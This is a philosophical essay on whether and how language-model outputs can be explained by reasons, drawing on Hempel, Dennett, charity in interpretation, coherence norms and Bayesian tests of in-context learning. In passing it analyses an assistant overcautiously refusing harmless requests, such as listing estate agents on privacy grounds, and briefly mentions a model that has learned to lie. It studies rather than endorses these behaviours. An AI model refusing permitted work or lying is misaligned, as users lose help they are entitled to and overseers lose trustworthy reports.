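In 1982, the computer scientist Newell stated a similar principle, that a system will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. He used it to describe computers at what he called the knowledge level, where we specify a system's goals, its possible actions and what it knows, but not how it stores or processes that knowledge. Two programs that hold the same knowledge in different formats are alike at this level. Newell thought that the knowledge level exists in nature and is not just a convenient way of talking. An explainer who follows him therefore has to claim more than a follower of Popper does.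 She has to hold that the assistant really has the goal of protecting other people and really knows that giving out the address could endanger someone, though she doesn't have to say what steps lead from that goal and knowledge to a refusal.

The philosopher of mind Dennett called his method of predicting a system's behavior the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its position and purpose, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. We can predict a good chess program's move by asking which move is best, without having seen its code. We could also predict the move from the program's design or its physics, but using physics would take far longer. Dennett recalls a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early." This description was useful and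 accurate, although nothing in the program explicitly stated that policy.

On Dennett's view, a system that we can predict reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs, and there is no further question of whether it really has them. The explainer is claiming that the system's behaviour follows a pattern, including in cases that have not come up. If an assistant values privacy in this sense, we should expect it to also withhold the person's phone number and a photograph of her front door. Nothing in the network has to correspond to the belief that the person has not agreed.

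All three methods can succeed even if the system did not reason in the way we would reconstruct. Hempel discusses an experiment by Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel that illustrates how this is possible. Their subjects repeatedly chose between two gambles, each of which offered a small gain or a small loss of money depending on something like the roll of a specially marked die. The results fitted the hypothesis that people choose the gamble with the higher expected utility, where

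expected utility = p × u(gain) + (1 − p) × u(loss).

Here p measures how likely the subject takes a gain to be, and u measures how much an outcome is worth to her. Generally, p differed from the true odds and u was not proportional to the money, and the experimenters had to infer both from the subjects' choices. The subjects chose as if they were trying to maximise expected utility, but they normally had no idea what the numbers were, so they could not have used them in deciding.

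Similarly, "the assistant declined as if it had weighed the user's wishes against the person's privacy" is a claim about which requests it declines. "The assistant declined because it weighed them" is also a claim about how the refusal came about. Successful predictions support the first claim directly, but they support the second only if weighing explains the pattern better than alternatives such as many separately learned associations.

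Hempel thinks Dray's constructed calculations overlook this difference. If someone decided in a flash, no calculation took place, and an explanation that cites one is "simply fictitious". But he thinks Dray is partly right, because drivers and surgeons deliberate a good deal while they are learning and later do the same things with little thought. We can explain an experienced surgeon's actions by a disposition she acquired partly through reasoning. It is less clear that we can explain an assistant's outputs this way. If it learned to refuse by being trained on human rankings, the raters may have thought about privacy while the network only adjusted to their preferences. The reconstruction would then describe the raters' reasoning, not the assistant's.

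### The principle of charity and its danger

To reconstruct someone's reasoning, we have to assume that they are fairly reasonable and that most of what they believe is true. Quine and Davidson both argued that interpretation depends on this assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past, and a companion with good eyesight says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If he has a clear view, it is more plausible that he uses the word "yawl" differently from us than that he mistook the ketch for a yawl. If we were willing to attribute any error to him, however implausible, we could take his words to mean anything.

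The danger is the one that Hempel's schema already faced, that an interpreter can choose whatever beliefs and aims make the output rational. Suppose, in the flowers case, that it is worth 1 for the flowers to arrive, that it does *h* times as much harm for a stalker to learn the address, and that the assistant gives probability *p* to the user's being a stalker. By the standard of expected value it should decline if

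p × h > (1 − p) × 1.

If the model declines, we can say that it thinks one user in ten is a stalker and that the harm is 20 times as great as the benefit, so the expected harm of 2 exceeds the expected benefit of 0.9. We can equally well say that it thinks half of all users are stalkers and that the harm is 4 times as great, so the expected harm is still 2 and the expected benefit is 0.5. If it gives her the address, we can lower *p* to 0.01 and keep *h* at 20, or keep *p* at 0.1 and lower *h* to 5. Each of these choices makes the output rational, and we can't tell from the output alone which is right.

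We can reconstruct reasons for stranger outputs too if we make stranger assumptions. Suppose the assistant says that it cannot share the address, then prints it in the next line. Perhaps it wanted to register an objection before obliging her. If it replies with a recipe for onion soup, perhaps it believed that she was about to embarrass herself and wanted to distract her. These reconstructions are absurd, but each would make the output rational if its premises were true. So finding a rational reconstruction of an output is not evidence that the reconstruction is correct.

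This can happen even with well-documented human decisions. In 1870 the Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck edited a telegram from his king before publishing it, to provoke France into war. In his memoirs he explained why he wanted war and why he expected the edited text to bring it about. As Hempel notes, neither Bismarck nor his historians mention every alternative he must have considered, such as other ways of editing the text. It is plausible that he thought these less promising, but the only evidence for this is that he did not choose them, and inferring his expectations from his choice assumes that he was rational.

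Dray's demand for positive evidence is a partial remedy. He accepts that we should presume people act for sufficient reasons, and that if our first reconstruction fails, we should look for further, perhaps "queer", beliefs that would make the action rational. But he requires evidence for those beliefs beyond the need to rationalise this one action. For an assistant, we could estimate *p* and *h* from its answers to some requests and use them to predict its answers to others, much as researchers do when they test Bayesian models of a system's beliefs. If it really assigns a probability of one half to a user being a stalker, it should also be reluctant to tell her when the person's shop closes.

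### When to stop looking for reasons

Dray thought it a dogma that every action must have a rationale. In his words, "We give reasons if we can, and turn to empirical laws if we must." In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) ask when we should turn from reasons to empirical laws to explain language models. They begin by asking how such impressive models can behave in such apparently irrational ways, and compare this puzzle to the difficulty social scientists have had with strange behaviour in other cultures. They argue that pragmatic, pluralist approaches from the social sciences can help us understand language models and see when it is appropriate to regard a model's behaviour as irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

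A case from anthropology illustrates the difficulty. E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported in 1937 that the Azande of central Africa believed that a man inherits witchcraft from his father. It seems to follow that if one man is a witch, so are all the men of his clan, but the Azande did not accept this conclusion. An observer could call them inconsistent, but the philosopher Peter Winch argued that they had no interest in a general theory of witchcraft, and that the observer was pressing their beliefs towards a contradiction that had no bearing on how the Azande used those beliefs.

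We have less reason to be this charitable to a language model. The Azande farmed, raised children and settled disputes, so an observer already had a great deal of evidence that they generally acted for reasons, and could expect them to have reasons here too. With a model, we also have more evidence of other causes. For example, earlier language models often stated that there are two r's in "strawberry", though they could usually spell the word correctly. A better explanation than a false belief about the spelling is that the model receives the word as a few tokens and not as ten letters. This explanation doesn't mention reasons, and it leads us to expect similar mistakes with other words that the model can spell. If we attributed the mistake to a false belief, we would also have to say that the model forgot the spelling or didn't care enough to check.

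It is often less obvious which kind of explanation to prefer. In OpenAI's example of an assistant that refuses to list estate agents on grounds of privacy, a trigger may have caused the refusal, or the assistant may have wrongly believed that the agents' contact details were private. The second is a reason explanation that includes a false belief, like Trevelyan's explanation of what Louis did. To test the two explanations, the user could point out that the agents advertise their numbers. If the assistant then supplies the list, the false belief becomes more plausible. If it keeps refusing this and other harmless requests, but complies when the user replaces a single word with a synonym, the trigger explains all the refusals, while a reason explanation needs a new belief for each request.

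A pluralist can use different kinds of explanation for different things a model does. For example, an assistant might draft a sound budget but miscount the letters in a word while doing so. We can explain the budget rationally, by the aims the user gave the assistant, and the miscount by how text is split into tokens.

### Options that reasons leave open

Even a well-supported reconstruction may not single out one output. *Beyond ‘Rationalism’* (Bridges 2023) presents the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a person's reasons usually support several options, none more than the rest. Her reasons may be equally strong, or they may be incommensurable, so that she cannot rank the options. Raz rejected the "rationalist" view that people typically act on the strongest reason. He concluded that reasons only partly explain what someone does, and that something else, such as an attachment that reason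 permits but does not require, must explain why she chose one option over the others.

Bridges agrees with Raz about the options but rejects his conclusion. He doubts that explaining why someone did something requires explaining why she did it rather than something else. If M drove downtown to get a haircut, "to get a haircut" may be all her friend wanted to know. If the friend asks why she did not take the train, M can mention the new timetable and then blame the mayor for it. Each answer meets a different request for information, and none completes the explanation in an absolute sense. Some such requests may have no answer.

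The same is true of the flowers. The assistant could keep the address private in at least three ways: by declining, by suggesting a florist who will contact the recipient to arrange delivery, or by suggesting that the user ask the recipient for the address. Suppose that these replies have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that concern for privacy together with a wish to help supports the last two equally. A correct reconstruction would explain why none of the replies contains the address, but we would need the random draw to explain why the user got the florist rather than the suggestion to ask. The florist could also have been the more likely reply because of something that is not a reason for giving it, such as raters happening to prefer longer replies.

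*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises the same problem for the design of AI systems. One framework for keeping such systems under human control requires them to track reasons, which means identifying the human moral reasons relevant to a situation, weighing them and acting on the result. Kozlovski argues that its proponents have said little about cases where the weighed reasons do not favour a single action. For example, a passenger in a driverless car may want to be home in time for a football match but also want to be safe. If one route is slightly faster and another slightly safer, her reasons may not settle which to take, because the car could track all of them on either route.

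A user who asks why the assistant refused usually wants to know why it did not give her the address, so it matters whether complying would also have been rational. If the risk was small and the user's purpose kind, the reasons for sharing the address may have been as strong as the reasons against, or the two may not have been comparable on a common scale. An assistant that responded perfectly to those reasons could refuse on one run and comply on the next. "Because privacy matters" would then correctly state a reason for refusing, and might even state one the assistant took into account. But privacy mattered just as much on the run where the assistant complied, so it cannot explain why this run ended in a refusal.

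## Norms of rationality and whether they apply to language models

Reconstructing an output as the rational one requires a standard of rationality, and there are several. Suppose an assistant is helping a user plan a weekend in a city whose museum is closed on Mondays. Norms of coherence concern how beliefs fit together. Under these norms, the assistant should not believe both that the museum is open on Monday and that it is closed. Norms of evidence concern how beliefs fit the available information. If the user pastes in the museum's web page, which says it is closed on Mondays, the assistant should believe that. Norms of means and ends concern how choices fit aims and beliefs. If the assistant aims to get the user into the museum and believes it is closed on Mondays, it should plan the visit for Sunday.

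An assistant can satisfy some of these norms while violating others. If it maintains throughout that the museum is open on Monday and plans a Monday visit, its beliefs cohere and its plan suits its aim, but it has ignored the web page.

These norms don't apply to everything. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is not, because it has no beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call the toaster "arational" and ask whether a language model is more like the toaster or the person. They mainly consider norms of coherence, which they regard as the simplest case.

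### Why incoherence is a fault

A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a claim. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.8 that the museum is open on Monday and 0.4 that it isn't. If it bets at prices that match its credences, it will pay 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if the museum is open, and 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if it isn't. The two tickets cost 1.20 together, and exactly one of them wins, so the assistant gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whether or not the museum is open.

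Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book (Filbry, Melo and Gal 2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors*). It also works against credences that add up to less than 1. If the assistant's credences were 0.5 and 0.3, someone could buy both tickets from it for 0.80 and collect 1. A set of credences is open to a Dutch book exactly when it breaks one of the basic laws of probability.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued that incoherence is a fault without mentioning bets, so his argument could apply even to an assistant that loses nothing because it never bets. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. The Brier score measures the total inaccuracy of several credences by squaring each one's distance from the truth and adding the squares, so lower scores are better.

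| Credences in "open" and "not open" | Score if the museum is open | Score if it is not open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 | 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 |

The coherent pair is more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that score better however the world turns out, and that coherent credences are never outscored in this way. So anyone who aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent, even with no money at stake.

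### Which models coherence norms bind

Hofweber and colleagues hold that this argument applies to some language models and not to others. Their reasoning has five premises:

1. Some internal states of a language model represent the world.
2. A representation is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
3. Pretraining alone does not give a model's internal states this standard.
4. Training a model to be truthful can give them this standard.
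5. States that aim at truth ought to be logically consistent, and credences that aim at truth ought to obey the laws of probability.

They assume the first premise and support the second by comparing believing with imagining. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant when I am not a chef, nothing is wrong with my imagining, but if I believe it, my belief is defective simply because it is false.

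The third premise rests on the purpose of pretraining: a pretrained model's internal states are supposed to help it predict text. The model might develop a detailed picture of the world because that helps prediction, but a simpler, false picture might sometimes help more, and a model that used it would still be working as intended. Truth would therefore be useful to the model but would not be the standard for whether its internal states are correct.

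Post-training can make truth part of what a model's internal states are supposed to achieve. If human raters reward truthful answers, training adjusts those states partly for their contribution to truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues think that giving a model a camera, or pretraining it on text that developers chose for its truth, might have the same effect.

The fifth premise explains why consistency matters only for a model that aims to represent the world. The world contains no contradictions, so such a model should not hold contradictory beliefs. A model that has learned internet text well should reproduce the many contradictions in that text.

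To extend the argument to credences, we need to know what a model's credence is, since its probabilities are for tokens and not for claims about museums. Hofweber and colleagues propose what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. We ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, do the same for the ways it might disagree, and calculate

credence in *p* = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree)).

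Suppose we ask whether the museum is open on Monday. The model gives a probability of 0.60 to "yes", 0.04 to other ways of agreeing, 0.16 to ways of disagreeing, and 0.20 to evasions such as "I can't check opening hours." Its credence is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8. The formula leaves out the evasions because they don't indicate agreement or disagreement. If we then ask whether the museum is *not* open on Monday, the model might agree with a probability of 0.32 and disagree with a probability of 0.48, which gives a credence of 0.4. These are the credences that lost 0.20 on the bets. Hofweber and colleagues intend the definition to allow them, because a definition of credence should leave room for irrational believers.

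### Objections to the argument

If a model tends to answer "yes" to any question, the formula will assign it a high credence in both a claim and its negation. We would not conclude that a tired clerk who says "yes" to every tourist believes contradictions. We could instead ask the model whether a museum is open or closed on Monday. If the incoherence disappears, the formula was measuring the model's habit of saying "yes". Hofweber and colleagues also concede that their measure captures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

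A harder problem with the fourth premise is that raters can only reward what they think is true. Hofweber and colleagues mention this worry and leave it for later work, but it also threatens their fifth premise. They argued that a truthful model ought to be consistent because the world is consistent. But raters contradict one another, so if post-training teaches a model to match their opinions, its target may be as inconsistent as the internet.

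They could reply that what a state is supposed to do depends on the training's purpose. They already say that training on text selected for truth might give a model beliefs, but that training on text that merely happens to be true would not. But suppose two companies end up with the same weights, one by selecting true text and the other by luck. Coherence norms would bind only the first company's model, even though both models would give every user the same probabilities. If so, the fact that a norm binds a model can't by itself explain any of the model's outputs. To explain an output by a norm, we would need to show that the norm made a difference to what the network computes.

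Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to show. A model trained for truthfulness may give inconsistent answers because it failed to be rational or because it accurately learned inconsistent text. They suggest training a model from scratch on text whose degree of incoherence is known. In related work led by co-author Peter Hase, a model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training text was. Hofweber and colleagues take this to favour the view that rational norms are effective. That conclusion seems wrong, since a model that only learned its text would show the same pattern. It would be better evidence if a model trained for truthfulness were more coherent than the text it had learned from.

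### Rationality as a community's standard

Hofweber and colleagues derive norms of coherence from the aim of truth. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) instead derive all norms of rationality from social approval. Their theory is about people, whom they model as if each had a language model in her head.

In this theory, people decide what to do by predictive pattern completion. Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. This brings up relevant memories, for instance that she is hungry and likes apples. Her pattern-completion network then continues the sequence, as a language model continues a prompt, and the most likely continuation is that Alice eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The theory has no separate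 component that stores her preferences or maximises her satisfaction.

Before acting, people may also answer a series of questions. They may ask what their options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. Or they may ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Leibo and colleagues think the second series guides most social behaviour. On their view, acting rationally is one way of acting appropriately, because the first series is a procedure that certain communities teach and enforce. Economists, for example, reject papers that violate the axioms of expected utility.

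They support this with a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania. The bows are good enough to provide most of the meat in the makers' diet, but expert makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in the design. Most justified at least some of their choices by saying it was the Hadza way or the elders had taught them. The bows suit their purpose as if someone had worked out the best design, but the makers seem to have followed custom.

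On this view, two explanations of the flowers refusal that looked like rivals could both be true. One is that the model continues the part of a cautious assistant, and the other is that a norm of privacy guided the refusal. For Leibo and colleagues, the usual way to follow a norm is to ask "What does someone like me do here?", so the model could be following the privacy norm by continuing the part.

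Norms can be explicit or implicit. People can state an explicit norm, such as a law, but can't state an implicit norm precisely. For example, people in one culture agree about who is standing too close during a conversation but can't give the rule for how far apart to stand. In a language model, an explicit norm corresponds to an instruction in the context, and an implicit norm to a pattern that training has put into the weights. Frequent repetition can turn one kind of norm into the other.

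Leibo and colleagues claim that when explicit and implicit norms conflict, the implicit ones appear to win. Someone can argue herself out of an explicit norm, such as an obligation to give money to distant strangers, by reflecting that richer people don't give, but argument hardly affects an implicit norm. They also point out that developers get a behaviour more reliably by changing a model's weights than by asking for it in a prompt. They discuss experiments in which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people a misleading table of results, described either as a test of a skin cream or as the effect of a ban on guns. Political loyalty distorted how people read the table about guns, and skill with numbers could make this worse. On their theory, an implicit norm attached to a person's political identity steers her reasoning, and she uses her skill with numbers to make better excuses.

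These examples show that implicit norms often override explicit ones, but not that they do so in general. Bob's request was a single sentence in Alice's memory, and it overrode her habit of eating apples. Leibo and colleagues say that a language model would need an explicit note, "this plate is edible", before it suggested that Alice eat a plate, which implies that such a note might work. So a developer who adds a rule to a prompt can't conclude from this theory that training will override it.

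### Can "a probable completion" define "rational"?

Leibo and colleagues call an action or thought rational if it is a probable completion of its context, which includes the currently active standards of argument and evidence. One of their own examples is a problem for this definition. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, many people immediately answer 10 cents. That is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Leibo and colleagues describe "10 cents" as a fast, high-probability completion, so if probability were enough to make a completion rational, this mistake would be rational too.

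They can reply that the active standards matter. If the context includes the norm of writing down the equations and solving them, "5 cents" becomes the probable completion. But suppose a model is told to check every step as it multiplies two long numbers, and in 60% of runs it makes the same mistake in carrying a digit. The wrong product is the most probable completion even though the right norm is active. In other cases the rational completion is improbable. If nobody has found the proof of some theorem, a model is very unlikely to write it on a given run, but the proof would be just as valid if it did.

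The probability of an answer measures only how likely the model is to give it, so we need a norm of arithmetic to determine which answer is correct. An account of rationality must therefore use the norm to identify the model's mistakes, including those it usually makes.

Leibo and colleagues avoid this problem by saying that members of a community control what counts as rational by approving and disapproving. On this account, an answer is rational if it meets the community's standards of justification. Mathematicians would reject the wrong product however often a model produced it. The account explains why lawyers and physicists accept different kinds of argument. It also predicts that a model that has learned such standards will argue differently in a legal brief and a physics paper, even about the same accident.

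A community can approve of bad standards. If everyone in a town thought it fine to have a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation, a visitor could still sell them one ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and another that pays 1 if it is false, and make 0.20 on each pair. Leibo and colleagues allow that some standards, such as those of science, survive partly because they lead to successful predictions. That seems right, but it means that a standard needs more than approval to be good. Their theory is more convincing as an account of how people and models acquire norms of rationality than of what those norms require.

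### A Bayesian prediction for examples in a prompt

A norm of rationality is easier to test if it predicts exact numbers. The best-studied case is in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The norm tested there is Bayes' rule, which requires a believer to multiply her credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the new evidence given that hypothesis, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

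Hofweber and colleagues doubt that this norm applies to present language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that does not perceive the world. Examples in a prompt are a natural candidate, though. We can test whether a model's predictions conform to Bayes' rule as it is given more examples, without deciding whether the model has evidence in the full sense.

Suppose the prompt lists four flips of a coin, three heads and one tail, and we know nothing else about the coin. Let θ be the coin's probability of landing heads. A uniform prior treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first flip. The probability of the observed sequence is θ³(1 − θ), so the probability that the next flip is heads is

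∫θ⁴(1 − θ)dθ / ∫θ³(1 − θ)dθ = (1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In general, a Bayesian with a uniform prior adds one to the number of heads and two to the number of flips.

Now suppose she imagines the next flip before it happens. With probability 4/6 it is heads, and her prediction for the flip after it rises to 5/7. With probability 2/6 it is tails, and her prediction falls to 4/7. On average, her next prediction is

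(4/6 × 5/7) + (2/6 × 4/7) = 28/42 = 4/6,

exactly what it was before. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It makes sense because an imagined flip carries no information about the coin. A model that moved to 0.8 after an imagined head and 0.6 after an imagined tail would violate it, since its average prediction would rise from 0.67 to 0.73 without any new evidence.

This property makes the Bayesian explanation harder to protect from refutation than Hempel's schema was, because it holds for every prior. If a model violates the property, a defender can't save the explanation by attributing a different prior to the model. The property does assume that the flips are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probability. A Bayesian could rationally violate the property if they suspected that somebody had invented the sequence and that people who invent sequences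 alternate too often.

Satisfying the property proves less. A model that repeats the observed frequency gives heads a probability of 3/4 after three heads and one tail, then 4/5 if the next flip is heads or 3/5 if it is tails. Its average next prediction is (3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 3/5) = 3/4, so it satisfies the property. But after a single head it would be certain that every later flip will be heads, which is not a sensible conclusion about a coin.

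### Tests on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on models including Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT-3 and its successors. In one experiment, they gave a model 50 flips of a coin whose probability of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had it continue the sequence many times. They checked whether its continuations drifted more than those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

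Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further flips, more models drifted outside that range. Most models also failed a version of the test that used numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed one in which the prompt described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

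Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to illustrate why a model's predictions should not change, on average, without new observations. If a company reviews a trial of 100 patients after 50 and has a language model fill in the remaining patients' results, the model's prediction for patient 100 could differ, on average, from its prediction for patient 51, although nobody has observed anything new. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

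The failures over long runs are weaker evidence than those over short ones, because small errors accumulate. If a model follows Bayes' rule but has a 1% chance of departing from it at each flip, its chance of doing so at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, over 25 flips, and about 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, and they limited the length of the runs and removed outliers to reduce it.

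GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were worse at following the coin than the largest GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may be responsible. Hofweber and colleagues hold that post-training can bring a model under norms of rationality in the first place. The results show that training a model to be a better assistant need not make it more coherent. They don't refute Hofweber and colleagues, since people also violate norms that apply to them.

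A model whose predictions drift might not be treating the flips as exchangeable, so it helps to describe the coin in the prompt. In the main experiments of *BayesBench* (2026), the prompt describes the task as predicting flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Another version describes the coin as fair, in which case a Bayesian who believes the prompt should keep predicting heads with probability 1/2, however many heads have come up. The model answers with the letter A or B, and the experimenters vary which letter stands for heads so that a preference for the letter A isn't mistaken for a belief about the coin.

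Later work suggests the failures are more limited. According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orders of their examples. For example, three heads and one tail can come in four orders. If a model gave the probability of heads on the next flip as 0.60, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.73 for these orders, the average would be about 0.67, as Bayes' rule requires. But a prompt presents the flips in only one order, so a user could get the incorrect prediction of 0.60.

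Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same failure in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to answer the same question many times in a row, and read off its probabilities before each answer. A model's own answers add no new information about the question, so its probabilities should not shift on average, but they shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. When Kim and colleagues began with five answers from separate runs already in the prompt, the drift mostly disappeared.

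A model's probabilities must settle down for the martingale property to hold, but their settling does not prove that it holds. It is also unclear which probabilities to count as the model's credences, because an ordinary user asks only once and so gets an answer from before the probabilities settle.

### A rational trade-off during training

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask under what assumptions a model's behaviour is Bayesian, whereas the debate so far assumes that a model either is Bayesian or is not. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, they trained small networks from scratch on three kinds of task. In the simplest, each sequence lists balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network has to predict the next ball. With only two colours of ball, this would be the coin problem.

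They found that the networks moved between two Bayesian strategies. The generalizing strategy assumes that the urn could have any mixture of balls, which for a coin means a uniform prior. The memorizing strategy assumes that the urn is one of those from training. Suppose a network was trained on just two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads 90% of the time. After three heads and one tail, the generalizing strategy predicts heads with a probability of 4/6, or about 0.67. Under the memorizing strategy, the biased coin is slightly more likely than the fair one, because 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 is greater than 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and the predicted probability of heads is about 0.72.

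Memorizing gives better predictions on the training coins, but it requires the network to store every one of them. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore treat training as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In slightly simplified form,

log odds of memorizing over generalizing = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK.

*N* is the amount of training, ΔL is how much more accurate memorizing is than generalizing on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for memorizing's greater complexity, which depends on a third parameter, β. Early in training, *N* is small, so the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy and the network generalizes. As *N* grows, the gain can overtake the penalty. The network's prediction is an average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by these odds.

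For example, let α be 0.5, γΔL be 0.01 and ΔK be 2. After 10,000 steps the log odds are 0.01 × 100 − 2 = −1, so memorizing gets a weight of 0.27 and the network should predict heads with probability 0.68. After 90,000 steps the log odds are +1, the weight is 0.73, and the prediction for the same four flips is 0.70.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, without looking at the networks' weights, and their formula also predicted the outputs of networks left out of the fitting. In the urn task, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97. The formula also implied that the time before a network switches from generalizing to memorizing should grow more than proportionally with the number of training tasks. Their experiments supported this, though the last two switches they observed came later than predicted.

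This is a much better explanation than a reconstruction that adjusts its premises after every output. A critic could still object that almost any behaviour is optimal under some constraints. Wurgaft and colleagues have a good answer, because they chose constraints with independent support and then predicted new cases. But their networks were small, two strategies accounted for nearly everything the networks did, and the predictions were about sequences like those in training. The explanation is also still an as-if one, since it does not show that anything in the network weighs accuracy against simplicity.

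### When the model can work out the answer

Falck and colleagues had their models continue a sequence without writing out any reasoning. Filbry and colleagues varied whether a model could write out its reasoning and run code. In one of their tasks, the model classified proteins by choosing experiments and observing the results. They invented new names and probabilities for the proteins each time, so the model could not remember the answers from pretraining. They gave it the prior and compared its credences after each result with those of an exact or approximate Bayesian calculation.

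The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. When they could reason first, recent models computed the exact credences in the simpler version and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated credences that have no exact formula. The claim that language models are not Bayesian therefore now needs qualification.

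This also counts against a general rule that implicit norms prevail in conflicts. A model's immediate guess comes from patterns in its weights, and here the written calculation often overrode it. The model may even write out Bayes' rule in its working and then apply it. That is better evidence that the norm guided the answer than a correct number alone, although one would still have to check that the answer depended on the working.

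A model may not have a single credence in a claim. After seeing a coin land heads three times and tails once, a model might give heads a probability of 0.75 if it has to answer at once, and 0.67 if it can calculate first. Hofweber and colleagues' formula, applied directly after the question, would give only the 0.75. That is the right credence to cite when explaining a forecast the model made at once, but the wrong one for a forecast it made after calculating, even though the model's weights are the same in both cases.

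## Whether a model can have reasons of its own

Even if a language model has a credence of 0.67 that a coin will land heads, it might still have no reasons for anything. The explanation "The assistant refused because the person had not agreed" implies that the assistant counted the lack of consent as a reason against sharing the address. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine-learning model can count anything as a reason for or against an output. Most of this debate concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "high risk" and "low risk". Some of the arguments are weaker when the system is a language model that can answer questions about what it did.

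### Judging a parole decision by its reasons

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli asks what we need to know about an automated decision to judge whether it was justified. Drawing on Dennett's intentional stance, he answers that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough if it lets us predict the system's behaviour.

One of his examples is a neural network that scores prisoners who are up for parole. We can treat the 80 facts it receives about each prisoner as beliefs, along with the generalizations its weights contain from training. For instance, it might class a prisoner as high risk if he is over 21 and his offence ranks above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness. We could then predict that it will class a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence ranked 7 as low risk. If we found instead that the network associates Hispanic heritage with crime,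 that would be enough to challenge its decision.

Zerilli claims that something in the network helps us predict its outputs, as a parole officer's beliefs would help us predict the officer's decisions. He does not claim that the network literally has beliefs. The only desire he attributes to it is to assign risk scores, which he concedes is somewhat trivial.

Zerilli defends such simple explanations by pointing out that we accept them from people. If a council bans tall buildings, we want to know the two or three considerations that influenced most councillors, such as protecting the parks, not what happened in their brains. A brain is at least as hard to understand as a neural network, so Zerilli thinks we should not normally demand a fuller explanation from a machine that does a person's job. If the factors we cite really influenced the decision, we should be able to predict the same decision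 from them, which gives us a way to check the explanation.

This check is too weak to establish what the system's reasons were. Zerilli himself considers a model that scores prisoners by age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, but does not take race as an input. He says an explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. But a prisoner who relied on that explanation would wrongly accuse the model of using race. Zerilli also mentions a real risk-assessment tool that uses 137 variables. Researchers could predict its scores from little more than a person's age and previous convictions, but this does not show that the tool ignored the other variables.

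Zerilli accepts that we sometimes need a deeper explanation. For example, a system may count asthma as a sign that a patient will recover from pneumonia. A doctor who knows this still can't tell whether to follow the system's advice. She also needs to know that hospitals treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively, which probably explains why more of them recover.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

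Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, consider the person who acts on a system's advice. In their example, Herbert chooses managers for a company using a program that ranks applicants. The program recommends rejecting April because she is a Black woman. Herbert has good grounds to trust the program because a watchdog has accredited it, so he rejects her. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination. Perhaps no one is responsible for it if nobody could have foreseen the program's bias.

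They then change the case so that Herbert has read the applications himself. He puts April in his top three because she has good grades from Yale, relevant experience, a foreign language and work experience abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The program leaves her out of its top three without explanation. It may be biased, or it may have detected something Herbert missed, for instance that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which is true, so his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her.

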